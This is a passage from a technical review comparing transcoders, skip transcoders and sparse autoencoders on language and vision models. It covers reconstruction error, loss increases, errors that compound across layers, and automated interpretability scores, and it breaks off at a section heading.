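*Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* studied the sixth layer of Pythia 160M, where the affine map explains 74 percent of the variance (71 percent if the paper counts layers from zero). A skip transcoder there could reach a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of about 0.26 without using any features. The two experiments used different text, but Whipp found that changing the kind of text changed the share of variance explained by only 3 to 7 percentage points on average.

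Larger models may differ. In the two layers of TinyLlama 1.1B that Whipp tested, an affine map explained just 4 to 7 percent. TinyLlama has gated MLP layers, as Gemma does, but two layers are too few to tell whether a skip in Gemma could also capture little.

These shares can overstate how well the affine map approximates the layer, because coordinates with large values contribute most to the total variance. In GPT-2's third layer, the map explains 99.6 percent of the total variance but only 16 percent for the median output coordinate. Nearly all of the variance it explains lies along a single direction with very large activations. A skip transcoder trained on this layer could therefore have an excellent FVU even if the skip and the features both missed most of what the layer does.

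Another way to judge the affine map is to put it in the layer's place and measure perplexity, the exponential of the cross-entropy loss. Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, did this one layer at a time:

| Model | Smallest rise in perplexity | Largest rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.38% | 3.7% |
| Pythia 160M | 8.6% | 118% |
| Pythia 410M | 3.1% | 29% |
| Pythia 1B | 7.4% | 32% |
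| Pythia 2.8B | 1.9% | 513% |

The figures for the three smaller Pythia models come from five or six layers each. Of the layers tested in Pythia 160M, the sixth again had the smallest rise in perplexity, 8.6 percent, which corresponds to a loss increase of about 0.08. A small rise can mean that the layer is nearly linear or that it matters little to the prediction. A good fit also doesn't guarantee a small rise. In the first layer of Pythia 160M, Whipp's affine map explained 92 percent of the variance, but replacing the layer with it raised perplexity by 52 points.

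Anyone who runs this control with a skip transcoder should solve for the affine map exactly. After 3,000 steps of ordinary training, a linear map on GPT-2's second layer explained about 25 percent of the variance, while the exact solution explains 95 percent. Whipp estimates that training would need around 50,000 steps to match the exact solution. An undertrained control would make the features look better than they are. The same slow convergence could affect $W_{\mathrm{skip}}$ in a short training run and leave the features to model some of the linear part. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) derives best-fitting polynomials, including linear ones, from an MLP's weights. These could serve as another baseline, but the method assumes Gaussian inputs, and real activations may not be Gaussian.

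An SAE can't fairly be given the same skip connection. Its input is also its target, so the skip could simply be the identity matrix and copy the vector perfectly, with an FVU of 0 and no active features. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* therefore sensibly trained its comparison SAE without a skip. As a result, the skip transcoder and the SAE differ both in the encoder's input and in whether a dense path contributes to the output. Only comparing a plain transcoder with the SAE isolates the first difference. A closer match for the skip transcoder might be an SAE trained on what remains of the MLP output after subtracting the best affine prediction from the layer's input.

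### Does the skip help the features?

Paulo and colleagues argue that the skip connection frees features from redundant linear work. If part of the layer's response is the same linear map on every token, a plain transcoder has to approximate that part with several features, which take up some of the 32 that can be active on each token. With a skip connection, those places are free for computation that depends on context, and in their view the features it replaces were not worth interpreting.

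The toy layer supports only half of this defence. The skip did free up a feature, but the freed feature was the citation feature, which had a clear meaning. Linear computation can be as meaningful as nonlinear computation, and minimising squared error makes the skip fit whatever it can, meaningful or not. In a real model the linear part may well be more diffuse, and losing it from the feature list would then matter less. One could test the defence by subtracting the best affine map from the layer's output and checking whether a skip transcoder's features explain the remainder better than a plain transcoder's.

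Shabalin and Piotrowski provide indirect evidence by adding a skip to thresholded neurons instead of to a transcoder. They trained a linear correction on the neurons' combined output, then added a trainable skip from the layer's input. The skip lowered FVU for every model and number of neurons they tested. It did not lower the KL divergence from the original model's predictions, even though they trained the corrections on both measures. At least for neurons, the variance that the skip recovered seems to have had little effect on the model's behaviour.

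An affine path is easier to analyse than the MLP layer it partly replaces. If an earlier feature writes direction $u$ into the layer's input, the skip adds $W_{\mathrm{skip}}\,u$ to the output whatever else the input contains, so one can compute this term without running the model. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues point out that a chain of skips gives each feature an "effective decoder" in every later layer, much like a cross-layer transcoder, though on GPT-2 this did not produce better attribution graphs.

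### The residual stream transcoder

The skip also makes it possible to convert a transcoder for an MLP layer into one for the residual stream. If the stream before the layer is $r$, the stream afterwards is $r + y$. A skip transcoder that reads $r$ directly predicts the new stream as

$$r + \hat{y} = W_2\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_1 r + b_1) + (W_{\mathrm{skip}} + I)\,r + b_2,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Adding 1 to each diagonal entry of $W_{\mathrm{skip}}$ is enough, with no further training. Paulo and colleagues call the result a "residual stream transcoder". A plain transcoder can't absorb the identity in this way, because in Gemma 2 2B the identity has rank 2,304 and the 32 active features can supply only 32.

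The transcoders in Gemma Scope 2 take the stream $r$ as input after a normalisation step that divides it by its overall size. The vectors $r$ and $2r$ therefore give the same input $x$, so no fixed matrix can recover the stream from $x$. One has to keep $r$ separately and add it to the transcoder's output. In Pythia models, attention and MLP layers run in parallel, so this sum leaves out the attention layer's output, which one must also add to get the stream after the whole block.

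The conversion adds the same $r$ to the prediction and the target, so the features and the size of the errors stay the same. The FVU can change considerably, because the errors are now divided by the variance of the stream instead of the variance of the MLP output. If the squared error is 3 and the MLP output has a variance of 10, the FVU is 0.3. If the stream after the layer has a variance of 100, the converted transcoder has an FVU of 0.03. This FVU is much harder to reach with a residual-stream SAE, which has to rebuild the entire stream from its active features, while the converted transcoder passes most of the stream through unchanged.

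## What is lost when a dictionary replaces the layer

The natural comparison for a transcoder's reconstruction is with an MLP-output SAE, since both are trained to reconstruct the MLP's output. To compare them at equal sparsity, researchers train several dictionaries of each kind with different sparsity settings and plot each one's error, or the loss increase it causes, against its L0. At any given L0, the kind with the lower curve reconstructs better. Such experiments have given conflicting results.

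### Two early comparisons with opposite results

Dunefsky and colleagues plotted the increase in loss against L0 for GPT2-small, Pythia 410M and Pythia 1.4B, using 3.2 million tokens of web text. For comparison, they also replaced the MLP layer's output with its average over the text, about the crudest replacement possible. At a given L0, the transcoders raised the loss by the same amount as the SAEs or less in all three models, and the gap seemed to widen in the larger models.

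The design favoured transcoders in one respect. To save compute, Dunefsky and colleagues tuned the learning rate only on transcoders and used the same rate for the SAEs. They acknowledge that SAEs with better settings might have outperformed the transcoders. The experiment is therefore good evidence that transcoders lose little or nothing compared with SAEs, but weaker evidence that they reconstruct better.

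*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) found the opposite on a larger and newer model. It was Google DeepMind's first large release of SAEs. The release covered the Gemma 2 models and included one set of transcoders for the MLP layers of Gemma 2 2B. At a given L0, these transcoders raised the model's loss more than the MLP-output SAEs did, in layers throughout the model.

Lieberum and colleagues trained the SAEs and transcoders the same way, except for two steps they used only for the SAEs. They initialized each SAE's encoder matrix as the transpose of its decoder matrix, so each feature at first read the same direction it wrote. They also subtracted the decoder's constant term from the SAE's input before encoding. Neither step makes sense for a transcoder, because its input and output are in different spaces. As a result, the SAEs may simply have had a better starting point.

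Lieberum and colleagues list four possible reasons for the reversal:

- Transcoders may scale less well than SAEs to larger models or to modern architectures. Gemma 2 has gated MLP layers, for example, and GPT2-small does not.
- JumpReLU, which they used for both kinds of dictionary, may help SAEs more than it helps transcoders. Dunefsky and colleagues had used plain ReLU.
- Other improvements in training may also have helped SAEs more. The earlier experiment used a low learning rate and took no measures against dead features, which are features that never fire.
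- One of the implementations may contain a mistake, either in the Gemma transcoders or in the SAEs of the earlier experiment.

Gemma 2's architecture may be another reason. Unlike GPT2-small, Gemma 2 rescales the output of each MLP layer before adding it to the residual stream, and the SAEs in Gemma Scope reconstruct the rescaled vector. A transcoder with the same target has to reproduce both the layer and the rescaling. The rescaling divides the output by its overall size, which is awkward to reproduce with a sum of features that each respond to one direction in the input. The SAE avoids this problem because its input is already rescaled.

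### The skip transcoder against the SAE

Paulo and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2025 and added skip transcoders as a third method. They trained MLP-output SAEs, plain transcoders and skip transcoders on Pythia 160M, but only SAEs and skip transcoders on Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. For each model, they trained every dictionary on the same data. All the dictionaries used TopK, so those with the same $k$ have the same L0.

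Paulo and colleagues trained their dictionaries only to minimize the mean squared error between the dictionary's output and the MLP layer's output. Many TopK dictionaries add a loss term from Gao and colleagues, which revives dead features by training them to predict what the live features missed. Paulo and colleagues omitted this term for all their dictionaries. Although consistent, this choice may not be neutral, because it hurts whichever kind of dictionary has more dead features. They also used these dictionaries in their interpretability tests.

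Here are the loss increases:

| Model | Active features | SAE | Plain transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 32 | 1.10 | 1.23 | 0.73 |
| Pythia 160M | 64 | 0.79 | 1.46 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 1.60 | not trained | 0.53 |

These figures are almost certainly percentages of the model's original loss, not amounts of cross-entropy. In Balogh's experiments on Pythia 160M, replacing one MLP layer with an affine map alone raised the cross-entropy by between 0.08 and 0.78, depending on the layer. A skip transcoder has 32 active features as well as an affine map, so it should do better, but an increase of 0.73 would be nearly as bad as the worst of Balogh's replacements. If the original loss is about 3, an increase of 0.73 percent is only about 0.02, which is much more plausible for a single layer. The ranking of the dictionaries is the same in either unit.

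The skip transcoder has the smallest loss increase in every row. On Pythia 160M, it does better with 32 active features than the SAE does with 64. On Gemma 2 2B, its loss increase is a third of the SAE's.

The plain transcoder does worse than the SAE in both rows where it appears. Its loss increase is 12 percent larger than the SAE's with 32 active features and 85 percent larger with 64. Reading the layer's input instead of its output therefore did not improve the reconstruction on Pythia 160M. The skip transcoder's whole advantage over the SAE comes from the skip connection, an affine map that nobody has interpreted. The paper's title refers to transcoders in general, but only the skip version beats SAEs on this measure.

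In the table, the plain transcoder's loss increase unexpectedly grows from 1.23 to 1.46 when the number of active features doubles, although the other two dictionaries improve. More active features should at least reduce the squared error. One training run may have gone badly, or the extra features may have reduced the error in directions that have little effect on the model's predictions. Either way, the 85 percent gap is less reliable than the 12 percent one.

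The Gemma row does not show how a plain transcoder would have done, but Lieberum and colleagues had earlier found plain transcoders worse than SAEs on the same model. Together, the two experiments suggest that the skip matters a great deal on Gemma 2 2B as well. They used different activation functions and training recipes, though, so subtracting one result from the other would not give a reliable estimate of the skip's contribution.

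Anyone could use Gemma Scope 2 to repeat the three-way comparison more cleanly on Gemma 3, because it includes transcoders with and without a skip, as well as MLP-output SAEs with the same widths and target L0 values.

McDougall and colleagues also fine-tuned a selection of these dictionaries with a loss that combines the squared error (MSE) with the KL divergence from the original model's predictions:

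$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\mathrm{MSE} + \alpha\beta\,\mathrm{KL}}{1+\beta}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\mathrm{MSE}}{\mathrm{KL} + 10^{-8}}.$$

The factor $\alpha$ puts the two terms on the same scale, so $\beta$ alone sets their relative weight. With $\beta = 1$ the terms count equally, and setting $\beta = 0$ gives ordinary training. Comparing dictionaries trained this way would come closer to measuring how well each kind can preserve the model's behaviour.

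### Tests on released dictionaries

Ye and colleagues tested public dictionaries rather than training their own. They used SAEBench, a suite of tests for SAEs that covers reconstruction, automated interpretability, sparse probing and several kinds of intervention. They mainly wanted to know whether SAEs and transcoders improve on the MLP layer's own neurons, so they ran the same tests on the neurons, both with all of them active and with only the top ten. They also used the neurons of a model with random weights as another baseline.

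The study covers five language models, but the main results come from layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B. The Gemma dictionaries have 16,384 features each, and the SAE is trained on MLP outputs. The study had no transcoder for the Llama model because training a full set for a model that large is expensive for a university group. The main comparison between SAEs and transcoders therefore uses only one layer of one model.

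In that layer, the transcoder explained 63.7 percent of the variance and the SAE explained 69.9 percent, so the transcoder's squared error was about a fifth larger. Both were far more accurate than the top ten neurons. On Llama 3.1 8B, the SAE explained 59.4 percent of the variance and the top ten neurons explained 23.8 percent.

Both Gemma dictionaries come from Gemma Scope, and the transcoder belongs to the same set that Lieberum and colleagues had already found to reconstruct less well than SAEs, so this result does not independently confirm theirs. If an implementation mistake caused the earlier result, it would affect this one too. Gemma Scope also offers several SAEs for each layer with different L0 values, so the size of the gap depends partly on the choice of SAE.

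Explained variance is also an odd measure for a comparison that includes complete sets of neurons. With all its neurons active, the MLP layer scores a perfect 1 because it reproduces itself, and the layer with random weights does too, although it has learned nothing. The score is informative only for dictionaries that approximate the layer with few features.

### A matched pair in an image model

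The comparison in *DifFRACT*, where transcoders did about as well as SAEs or slightly better, avoids most of these problems. For each of six combinations of depth and stream, it uses three transcoders and three SAEs with different sparsity penalties. All 36 dictionaries use ReLU and penalize the sum of the activations, and the two kinds differ only in the encoder's input.

An image generator of this kind starts from noise and removes it in several steps, using the same layers at each step. A layer's typical input changes as the image takes shape, so each dictionary in *DifFRACT* also receives the number of the current step. Without this information, the text-stream transcoders had twice the error or needed several times as many active features. The MLP layer itself works without the step number. Apparently, a transcoder can be poor at imitating a layer over a wide range of inputs, even when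 its training data covers that range.

These results concern squared error in a single layer. The experiment did not measure how much worse the images became with a transcoder or an SAE in place, so it has no measure equivalent to the loss increases for language models.

Across all these experiments, plain transcoders matched or beat SAEs when both used ReLU with a penalty on the sum of the activations, but did worse when both used JumpReLU or TopK. This fits Lieberum and colleagues' suggestion that newer training methods help SAEs more than transcoders, and extends it from JumpReLU to TopK. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), however, transcoders with TopK beat SAEs on every measure, though that model is unusual because its MLP layers use only a few neurons at a time. The other experiments also differ in their models and many training details, so the activation function may not be the cause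 of the pattern.

With similar training, a plain transcoder is usually fairly close to an SAE in accuracy, sometimes slightly ahead and sometimes slightly behind, which is surprising because the transcoder's task is harder.

### Errors that build up across layers

Every test so far has replaced one layer at a time. But an explanation of a model's behaviour usually involves many layers, and a readable version of the whole model requires replacing all of its MLP layers with transcoders. Each transcoder then receives a residual stream that the earlier ones have altered.

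Suppose the altered stream before layer $\ell$ differs from the original by a small vector $\delta_\ell$. Let $\varepsilon_\ell$ be the error that the transcoder makes on the original input, and $J_\ell$ its Jacobian. If we ignore the attention layers and the rescaling of the stream, the difference after the layer is roughly

$$\delta_{\ell+1} \approx \delta_\ell + J_\ell\,\delta_\ell + \varepsilon_\ell.$$

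The residual stream carries the difference forward unchanged. The difference also changes the transcoder's output, and the transcoder adds its own error. Single-layer tests measure only the error the transcoder adds.

For example, suppose that each of 12 layers adds an error of size 1, and all the errors are perpendicular to each other. If the layers pass the errors along unchanged, the total after the last layer is $\sqrt{12}$, or about 3.5. If each layer also enlarges the errors it receives by 10 percent, the total is about 6.5. If the layers don't enlarge the errors but the errors all point in the same direction, the total is 12. The same accuracy in each layer can lead to very different results for the whole model.

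The transcoder is also unlikely to respond to the inherited errors as the original layer would. A plain transcoder with few active features has a low-rank Jacobian, so most small changes in its input barely affect its output. It may fail to correct earlier errors that the original layer would have corrected. Transcoders are trained on the original model's activations, so the altered stream may contain inputs unlike any in their training data.

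*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect clearly in the image half of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The image half cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. An extra token summarizes the whole image, and CLIP classifies the image by comparing this summary with a text vector for each class name.

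The main version of the model has 12 layers. Chatzoudis and colleagues replaced its MLP layers with TopK transcoders, starting from the end of the model and working back. They tried both single-layer and cross-layer transcoders, with 128 active features per token in each layer. The table gives the percentage of images that the model classified correctly on two standard sets, with the replacement applied to all tokens:

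| MLP layers replaced | CIFAR-100, single-layer | CIFAR-100, cross-layer | ImageNet-100, single-layer | ImageNet-100, cross-layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.65 | 61.65 | 80.42 | 80.42 |
| Last 2 | 61.48 | 61.20 | 80.74 | 80.58 |
| Last 5 | 61.10 | 62.08 | 80.02 | 80.44 |
| Last 9 | 56.16 | 54.84 | 76.54 | 75.36 |
| All 12 | 53.89 | 51.12 | 70.10 | 68.90 |

Replacing the last five layers has almost no effect, but replacing all 12 lowers performance by 8 to 12 percentage points. Cross-layer transcoders do slightly worse than single-layer ones when they replace the whole model. This may be because a wrongly active feature in an early layer also writes to all later layers.

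On CIFAR-100, a layer's reconstruction error did not predict how much replacing it would hurt accuracy. The cross-layer transcoder reconstructed the first and last layers best, with an FVU of 0.04 or less, and did worst around the eighth to tenth layers, where FVU reached about 0.14. Yet replacing those middle-to-late layers did no harm, while adding the first three layers to the replacement lowered accuracy by several points. An error in an early layer passes through many more layers before it reaches the output. Errors on image patches in the last MLP layer can't affect the classification, because nothing after that layer uses those patches.

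Chatzoudis and colleagues found that accuracy stayed at its original level when they replaced the MLP outputs for the summary token only, even in all 12 layers. They suggest that the summary token draws on many layers and so depends less on any one. A simpler explanation is that the original MLP layers still processed every image patch, and the summary token gets its information about the image from the patches.

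Small differences in FVU can also lead to large differences in accuracy when transcoders replace every MLP layer. On a version of CLIP with smaller patches, cross-layer transcoders had an average FVU on ImageNet-100 of 0.050 with JumpReLU and 0.055 with TopK. Replacing all the MLP layers lowered accuracy by 1.2 points with JumpReLU and 3.4 points with TopK. A variant of TopK that allows negative activations had an FVU of 0.092 and lowered accuracy by 13.6 points.

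Chatzoudis and colleagues didn't test SAEs this way, and a fair comparison would be hard to make. With an SAE after every MLP layer, the original layers still run and respond as usual to errors from earlier SAEs. The test would therefore measure how well the SAEs preserve the model's information, but not whether a readable set of features can replace the layers' computation.

### Which layers are hardest to replace

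The hardest layers to reconstruct are in the middle of language models too. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders with 32,768 features per layer on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers. In one version, exactly ten features per layer are active on each token. Its fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is between 0.05 and 0.12 in the first few layers, rises above 0.40 in layers 15 to 19, and drops below 0.04 in the last layer. A test on one layer, such as layer 13 of the 26 in Gemma 2 2B, may therefore be a poor guide to the rest of the model.

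If some layers are harder than others, giving each the same number of active features is wasteful. The method the paper is named after instead allots 360 active features per token across all layers, choosing those with the highest scores. A feature's score is its activation multiplied by the combined length of its decoder directions, which favors features with a large effect on the output. After training, most of layers 10 to 22 had between 12 and 14 active features, while the last layer averaged fewer than one.

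Zhuo and colleagues compared this method with three others:

| Method | Active features per token | Average FVU |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 0.271 |
| TopK with ten features in every layer | 360 | 0.276 |
| BatchTopK across layers | 289 | 0.290 |
| JumpReLU | 452 | 0.322 |

During training, BatchTopK distributes a fixed number of active features across each batch of tokens. It switches to fixed thresholds when the model is in use. This switch reduced the number of active features below the planned level and raised the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) from 0.270 to 0.290.

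Letting the layers compete reduced the average FVU by only about half a percentage point. It improved 27 of the 36 layers, including the hardest ones, where FVU fell by 1.3 to 1.6 points. The last nine layers got worse because they lost most of their active features. Because errors build up, accuracy probably matters more in the earlier layers than in the last few, so the average may understate the benefit.

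JumpReLU came last despite having the most active features. For SAEs, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had found it at least as accurate as TopK. The contrast again fits the idea that JumpReLU suits SAEs better than transcoders, but it may simply reflect the settings used in this experiment. 41 percent of the JumpReLU features were dead, compared with about 3 percent for the TopK methods, and better settings might have kept more JumpReLU features alive.

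These FVUs measure each layer's reconstruction error given the original model's activations, so they don't include errors from earlier layers. Zhuo and colleagues also left out tokens with extreme activations, nearly all of which were the first token of a text. A few such tokens can account for much of a layer's variance, so FVUs from experiments that keep them are not directly comparable.

Using a larger dictionary or more active features reduces the error, but slowly. Zhuo and colleagues found that, with ten active features per layer, FVU falls in proportion to $m^{-0.16}$, where $m$ is the number of features per layer. At a fixed dictionary size, it falls in proportion to $k^{-0.13}$, where $k$ is the average number of active features per layer. Doubling the dictionary therefore removes about 11 percent of the error, and doubling the number of active features removes about 9 percent. If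 these trends continued well beyond the range of the experiment, halving the error would take a dictionary about 76 times as large or about 200 times as many active features. Starting from ten, that would mean around 2,000 active features in every layer, too many for anyone to read.

Some of the remaining error may not be worth removing. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that thresholded neurons with a small trained correction had a much higher fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) than transcoders did, but changed the model's predictions less.

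## Whether transcoder features are easier to interpret

Paulo and colleagues base their case for transcoders on automated interpretability, in which one language model writes an explanation of each feature and another tests it. Their dictionaries have too many features to check by hand.

### How automated scoring works

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built the pipeline used in the later comparison of SAEs and transcoders. It first runs the model over 10 million tokens of text and records where each feature fires. An explainer model then reads 40 short excerpts that activate one feature, with the active tokens marked, and writes a short description of what they have in common. Finally, a scorer model uses the description to predict where the feature fires in new excerpts. In the later comparison, Llama 3.1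 70B was both the explainer and the scorer.

Scoring can use three kinds of test. In detection, the scorer predicts whether the feature fires anywhere in an excerpt. In fuzzing, some tokens in the excerpt are marked, and the scorer predicts whether the feature fires on those tokens. In simulation, the scorer predicts how strongly the feature fires on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

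For example, one feature of an SAE on Gemma 2 9B fires on words such as "buffer". Given only the excerpts with the strongest activations, the explainer described the feature as something that separates or protects one thing from another. With that description, the scorer classified 80 percent of the fuzzing examples and 74 percent of the detection examples correctly. Given excerpts from the whole range of activations, the explainer produced a description that also covered "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and the scores rose to 95 and 93 percent. The feature therefore seems to respond to spelling as much as to an idea, and the clumsier explanation is better. A high score means that the explanation predicts the feature well, but the feature may still be trivial.

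In detection and fuzzing, half of the examples are active and half are not, so guessing scores 50 percent. The accuracy is therefore

$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity}),$$

where sensitivity is the share of active examples that the scorer accepts, and specificity is the share of inactive examples that it rejects. In ordinary text, most features are silent on more than 99.9 percent of tokens. Specificity matters far more there than in the test.

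Paulo, Mallen and colleagues also asked people to rate 81 explanations against about 700 excerpts. Fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the human ratings, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. The tests can give the same explanation very different scores. "Verbs that link a subject to additional information" scored 90 percent on fuzzing but 43 percent on detection. It describes the right kind of token, but such verbs are so common that the explanation doesn't help the scorer tell which excerpts activate the feature.

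### The scores of SAEs and transcoders

Paulo and colleagues scored about 500 features from each kind of dictionary. Here are the average accuracies, in percent:

| Model | Active features | Fuzzing: SAE | Fuzzing: plain | Fuzzing: skip | Detection: SAE | Detection: plain | Detection: skip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 32 | 74.6 | 85.4 | 86.4 | 70.2 | 78.7 | 80.9 |
| Pythia 160M | 64 | 71.8 | 83.7 | 86.9 | 67.2 | 77.5 | 81.1 |
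| Pythia 410M | 32 | 78.4 | – | 89.5 | 72.7 | – | 83.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 77.2 | – | 85.7 | 71.7 | – | 79.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 80.5 | – | 84.6 | 75.8 | – | 79.6 |

Skip transcoders beat MLP-output SAEs in every row on both tests. They also had higher correlations on simulation (0.42 to 0.51, against 0.28 to 0.35 for the SAEs), though each figure is based on only 50 features.

On Pythia 160M with 32 active features, the skip transcoder scores 11.8 points higher than the sparse autoencoder in fuzzing, and the plain transcoder scores 10.8 points higher. So unlike the gain in reconstruction, the gain in interpretability seems to come from encoding the layer's input and not from the skip connection.

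The lead in fuzzing shrinks from 11.8 points on the smallest model to 4.1 on the largest. With 500 features per dictionary, a 4-point difference is still much larger than chance would produce. If the lead kept shrinking, little of it would remain on models much larger than Gemma 2 2B. But model size may not be the cause, because the dictionaries for the larger models are also wider, and Llama and Gemma have gated MLP layers while Pythia does not.

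Paulo and colleagues drew equal numbers of test examples from ten bands of activation strength. Explanations are less accurate for weak activations in all the dictionaries, but accuracy falls more slowly for transcoders, with or without a skip. The scorer also produces fewer false positives on inactive text with transcoders. The slower decline is probably the most useful part of the result, since a feature whose meaning is clear only at its strongest activations will mislead anyone who finds it weakly active in a circuit.

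Transcoder features can still be hard to interpret when they activate weakly. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) describes a skip transcoder feature in SmolLM2-135M, a small open model. The feature fires inside Python documentation strings in the top seven of its ten activation bands, but on varied text unrelated to code in the bottom three.

Ye and colleagues found hardly any difference in interpretability between SAEs and transcoders. In a test similar to detection on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, the SAE scored 0.782 and the plain transcoder 0.790. The layer's ten most active neurons scored 0.772, and the layer with all its neurons active scored 0.710.

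Paulo and colleagues found a gap of 3.8 points in detection, while Ye and colleagues found a gap of 0.8. Both studies used Gemma 2 2B, so the model can't explain the difference, but they used different dictionaries. Ye and colleagues tested a plain transcoder from Gemma Scope, and Paulo and colleagues tested a skip transcoder with eight times as many features. Whatever made the Gemma Scope transcoders reconstruct worse than SAEs may also have affected their features. The near-tie is a reason to doubt that every transcoder will be easier to explain than a comparable SAE, but it is weaker evidence than the matched training runs of Paulo and colleagues.

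### What people see in the features

Ye and colleagues also inspected features by hand. One of them looked at 50 random features from each of four sources, without knowing the source of each, and read the ten texts with the strongest activations for each feature. The annotator labeled a feature superficial if it fired on a surface pattern, such as a particular word, punctuation or digits, and conceptual if it fired on something broader, such as a topic or a sentiment.

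| Source | Superficial | Conceptual | Uninterpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 6 | 8 | 36 |
| Ten most active neurons | 9 | 9 | 32 |
| SAE | 6 | 9 | 35 |
| Transcoder | 16 | 11 | 23 |

The annotator could make sense of 27 of 50 transcoder features but only 15 of 50 SAE features. A gap this large would arise by chance less than one time in twenty. But ten of the twelve extra features are superficial. Of the kind of features most interpretability researchers hope to find, the transcoder had 11 and the SAE had 9, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in samples of this size.

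After some practice on labelled examples, the same annotator then tried to guess which of four sources each feature came from. The annotator was right for 18 percent of the transcoder features and 13 percent of the SAE features, compared with 25 percent expected from random guessing, so the two evidently look much alike to a person reading their top examples.

In contrast, an earlier blind test found fewer superficial features in a transcoder than in an SAE. Dunefsky and colleagues judged 50 features from a transcoder on Pythia 410M and 50 from an SAE on the same layer's input. They found 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features interpretable. Of these, 6 transcoder features and 16 SAE features seemed to fire on a single token regardless of context. Each study covered only one layer, and the raters differed, so neither result is strong evidence about transcoders in general.

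The near-tie in the earlier test, where both encoders took the layer's input, may help explain the large gap that Paulo and colleagues found. An MLP-output SAE can't separate inputs that lead to the same output, such as the Polish and English surnames in the toy layer. Real outputs may mix inputs with much less in common, which would make the text that activates an SAE feature harder to sum up in a sentence. If so, the advantage comes from encoding the layer's input, not from predicting the layer's computation, and an SAE on the layer's input or on the residual stream might share it.

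The scores that Paulo, Mallen and colleagues report for Llama 3.1 8B give some support to the idea that the choice of site affects interpretability. Residual-stream SAEs had a median accuracy of 81 percent in fuzzing and 83 percent in detection, while MLP-output SAEs with the same number of features scored 79 percent in both. These gaps are smaller than most of those between SAEs and transcoders, so the choice of site may explain only part of the difference between the two methods.

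### What a high score establishes

A good explanation could describe something the model learned or a regularity already in the text. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained residual-stream SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies in which random numbers replaced the trained weights, so the copies had learned nothing about language. The fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped on the largest model, but the trained versions scored better on the smallest models.

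A random network still turns each token into the same vector every time, and its later layers preserve much of that information. An SAE can therefore learn a feature for a particular word, and "fires on the word X" is an easy explanation to write and test. When Heap and colleagues replaced the embeddings with a new random vector for each occurrence of a token, the scores fell to about chance.

The trained and random models did differ in how widely each feature's activation spread over different tokens. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they stood for more abstract ideas. In random models, features at every depth responded to only one token or a few.

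The result from Heap and colleagues shows that the transcoders' lead could consist partly of simple single-token features, which the hand inspection by Ye and colleagues also suggests. It doesn't show that the lead is illusory, because Heap and colleagues did not test transcoders. Measuring the spread over tokens for matched SAEs and transcoders would be an easy check. Ye and colleagues did include a random baseline in their own automated test, and the neurons of a randomly initialised Gemma 2 2B scored 0.679. The SAE scored 0.103 above that baseline, the transcoder 0.111 and the ten most active neurons 0.093.

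The pipeline also makes the tests too easy by picking inactive examples at random, since a random excerpt is unlikely to resemble the feature's usual text. Quirke and colleagues examined a feature with perfect fuzzing and detection scores that was explained as firing on the verb "search" and its variants. It does fire on such words, but several excerpts contain instances on which it does not fire, including one in a list of book titles. The tests could catch this only if they used inactive examples containing the word "search". Paulo, Mallen and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest drawing inactive examples from the text that activates similar features.

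All of these tests concern what makes a feature fire, so a transcoder's score would be the same if its decoder directions were scrambled. Some features are easier to explain by their effect on the model's output. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues found an SAE feature in Gemma 2 9B with a detection score of only 0.6, because its triggers follow no simple pattern. When they activated it artificially, the model produced words to do with reputation. In that layer, features with low fuzzing scores had slightly more explainable effects on average, so a feature whose triggers are easy to explain is not necessarily useful for steering.

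### Counting features or counting activations

The averages in these comparisons give every feature the same weight, however often it fires. Suppose a dictionary has 99 features that each fire on 0.1 percent of tokens and score 0.9, and one feature that fires on half of all tokens and scores 0.5. The plain average is 0.896. But most of the activations that a reader would meet come from the one bad feature. Weighting each score by how often the feature fires gives

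$$\frac{99 \times 0.001 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.5}{99 \times 0.001 + 0.5} \approx 0.57.$$

Quirke and colleagues ran into this problem with binary skip transcoders, in which every feature is either on or off. On SmolLM2-135M, binary features matched or beat ordinary ones in fuzzing when all features counted equally, but were often worse when features were weighted by frequency. The binary dictionaries had a few features that fired extremely often, one of them on more than half of all tokens, and nobody could say what these features meant. No feature in the ordinary skip transcoder fired on more than 10 percent of tokens. On the larger SmolLM2-1.7B, the binary version scored higher with either kind of average, though this result comes from a single training run.

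None of these studies compares transcoders and SAEs on frequency-weighted scores. Paulo and colleagues found that firing frequencies were distributed similarly in their SAEs and skip transcoders, which makes a large reversal less likely. A reversal is still possible, because the frequent features in one dictionary could be much harder to explain than those in the other.

### Neurons in a sorting test

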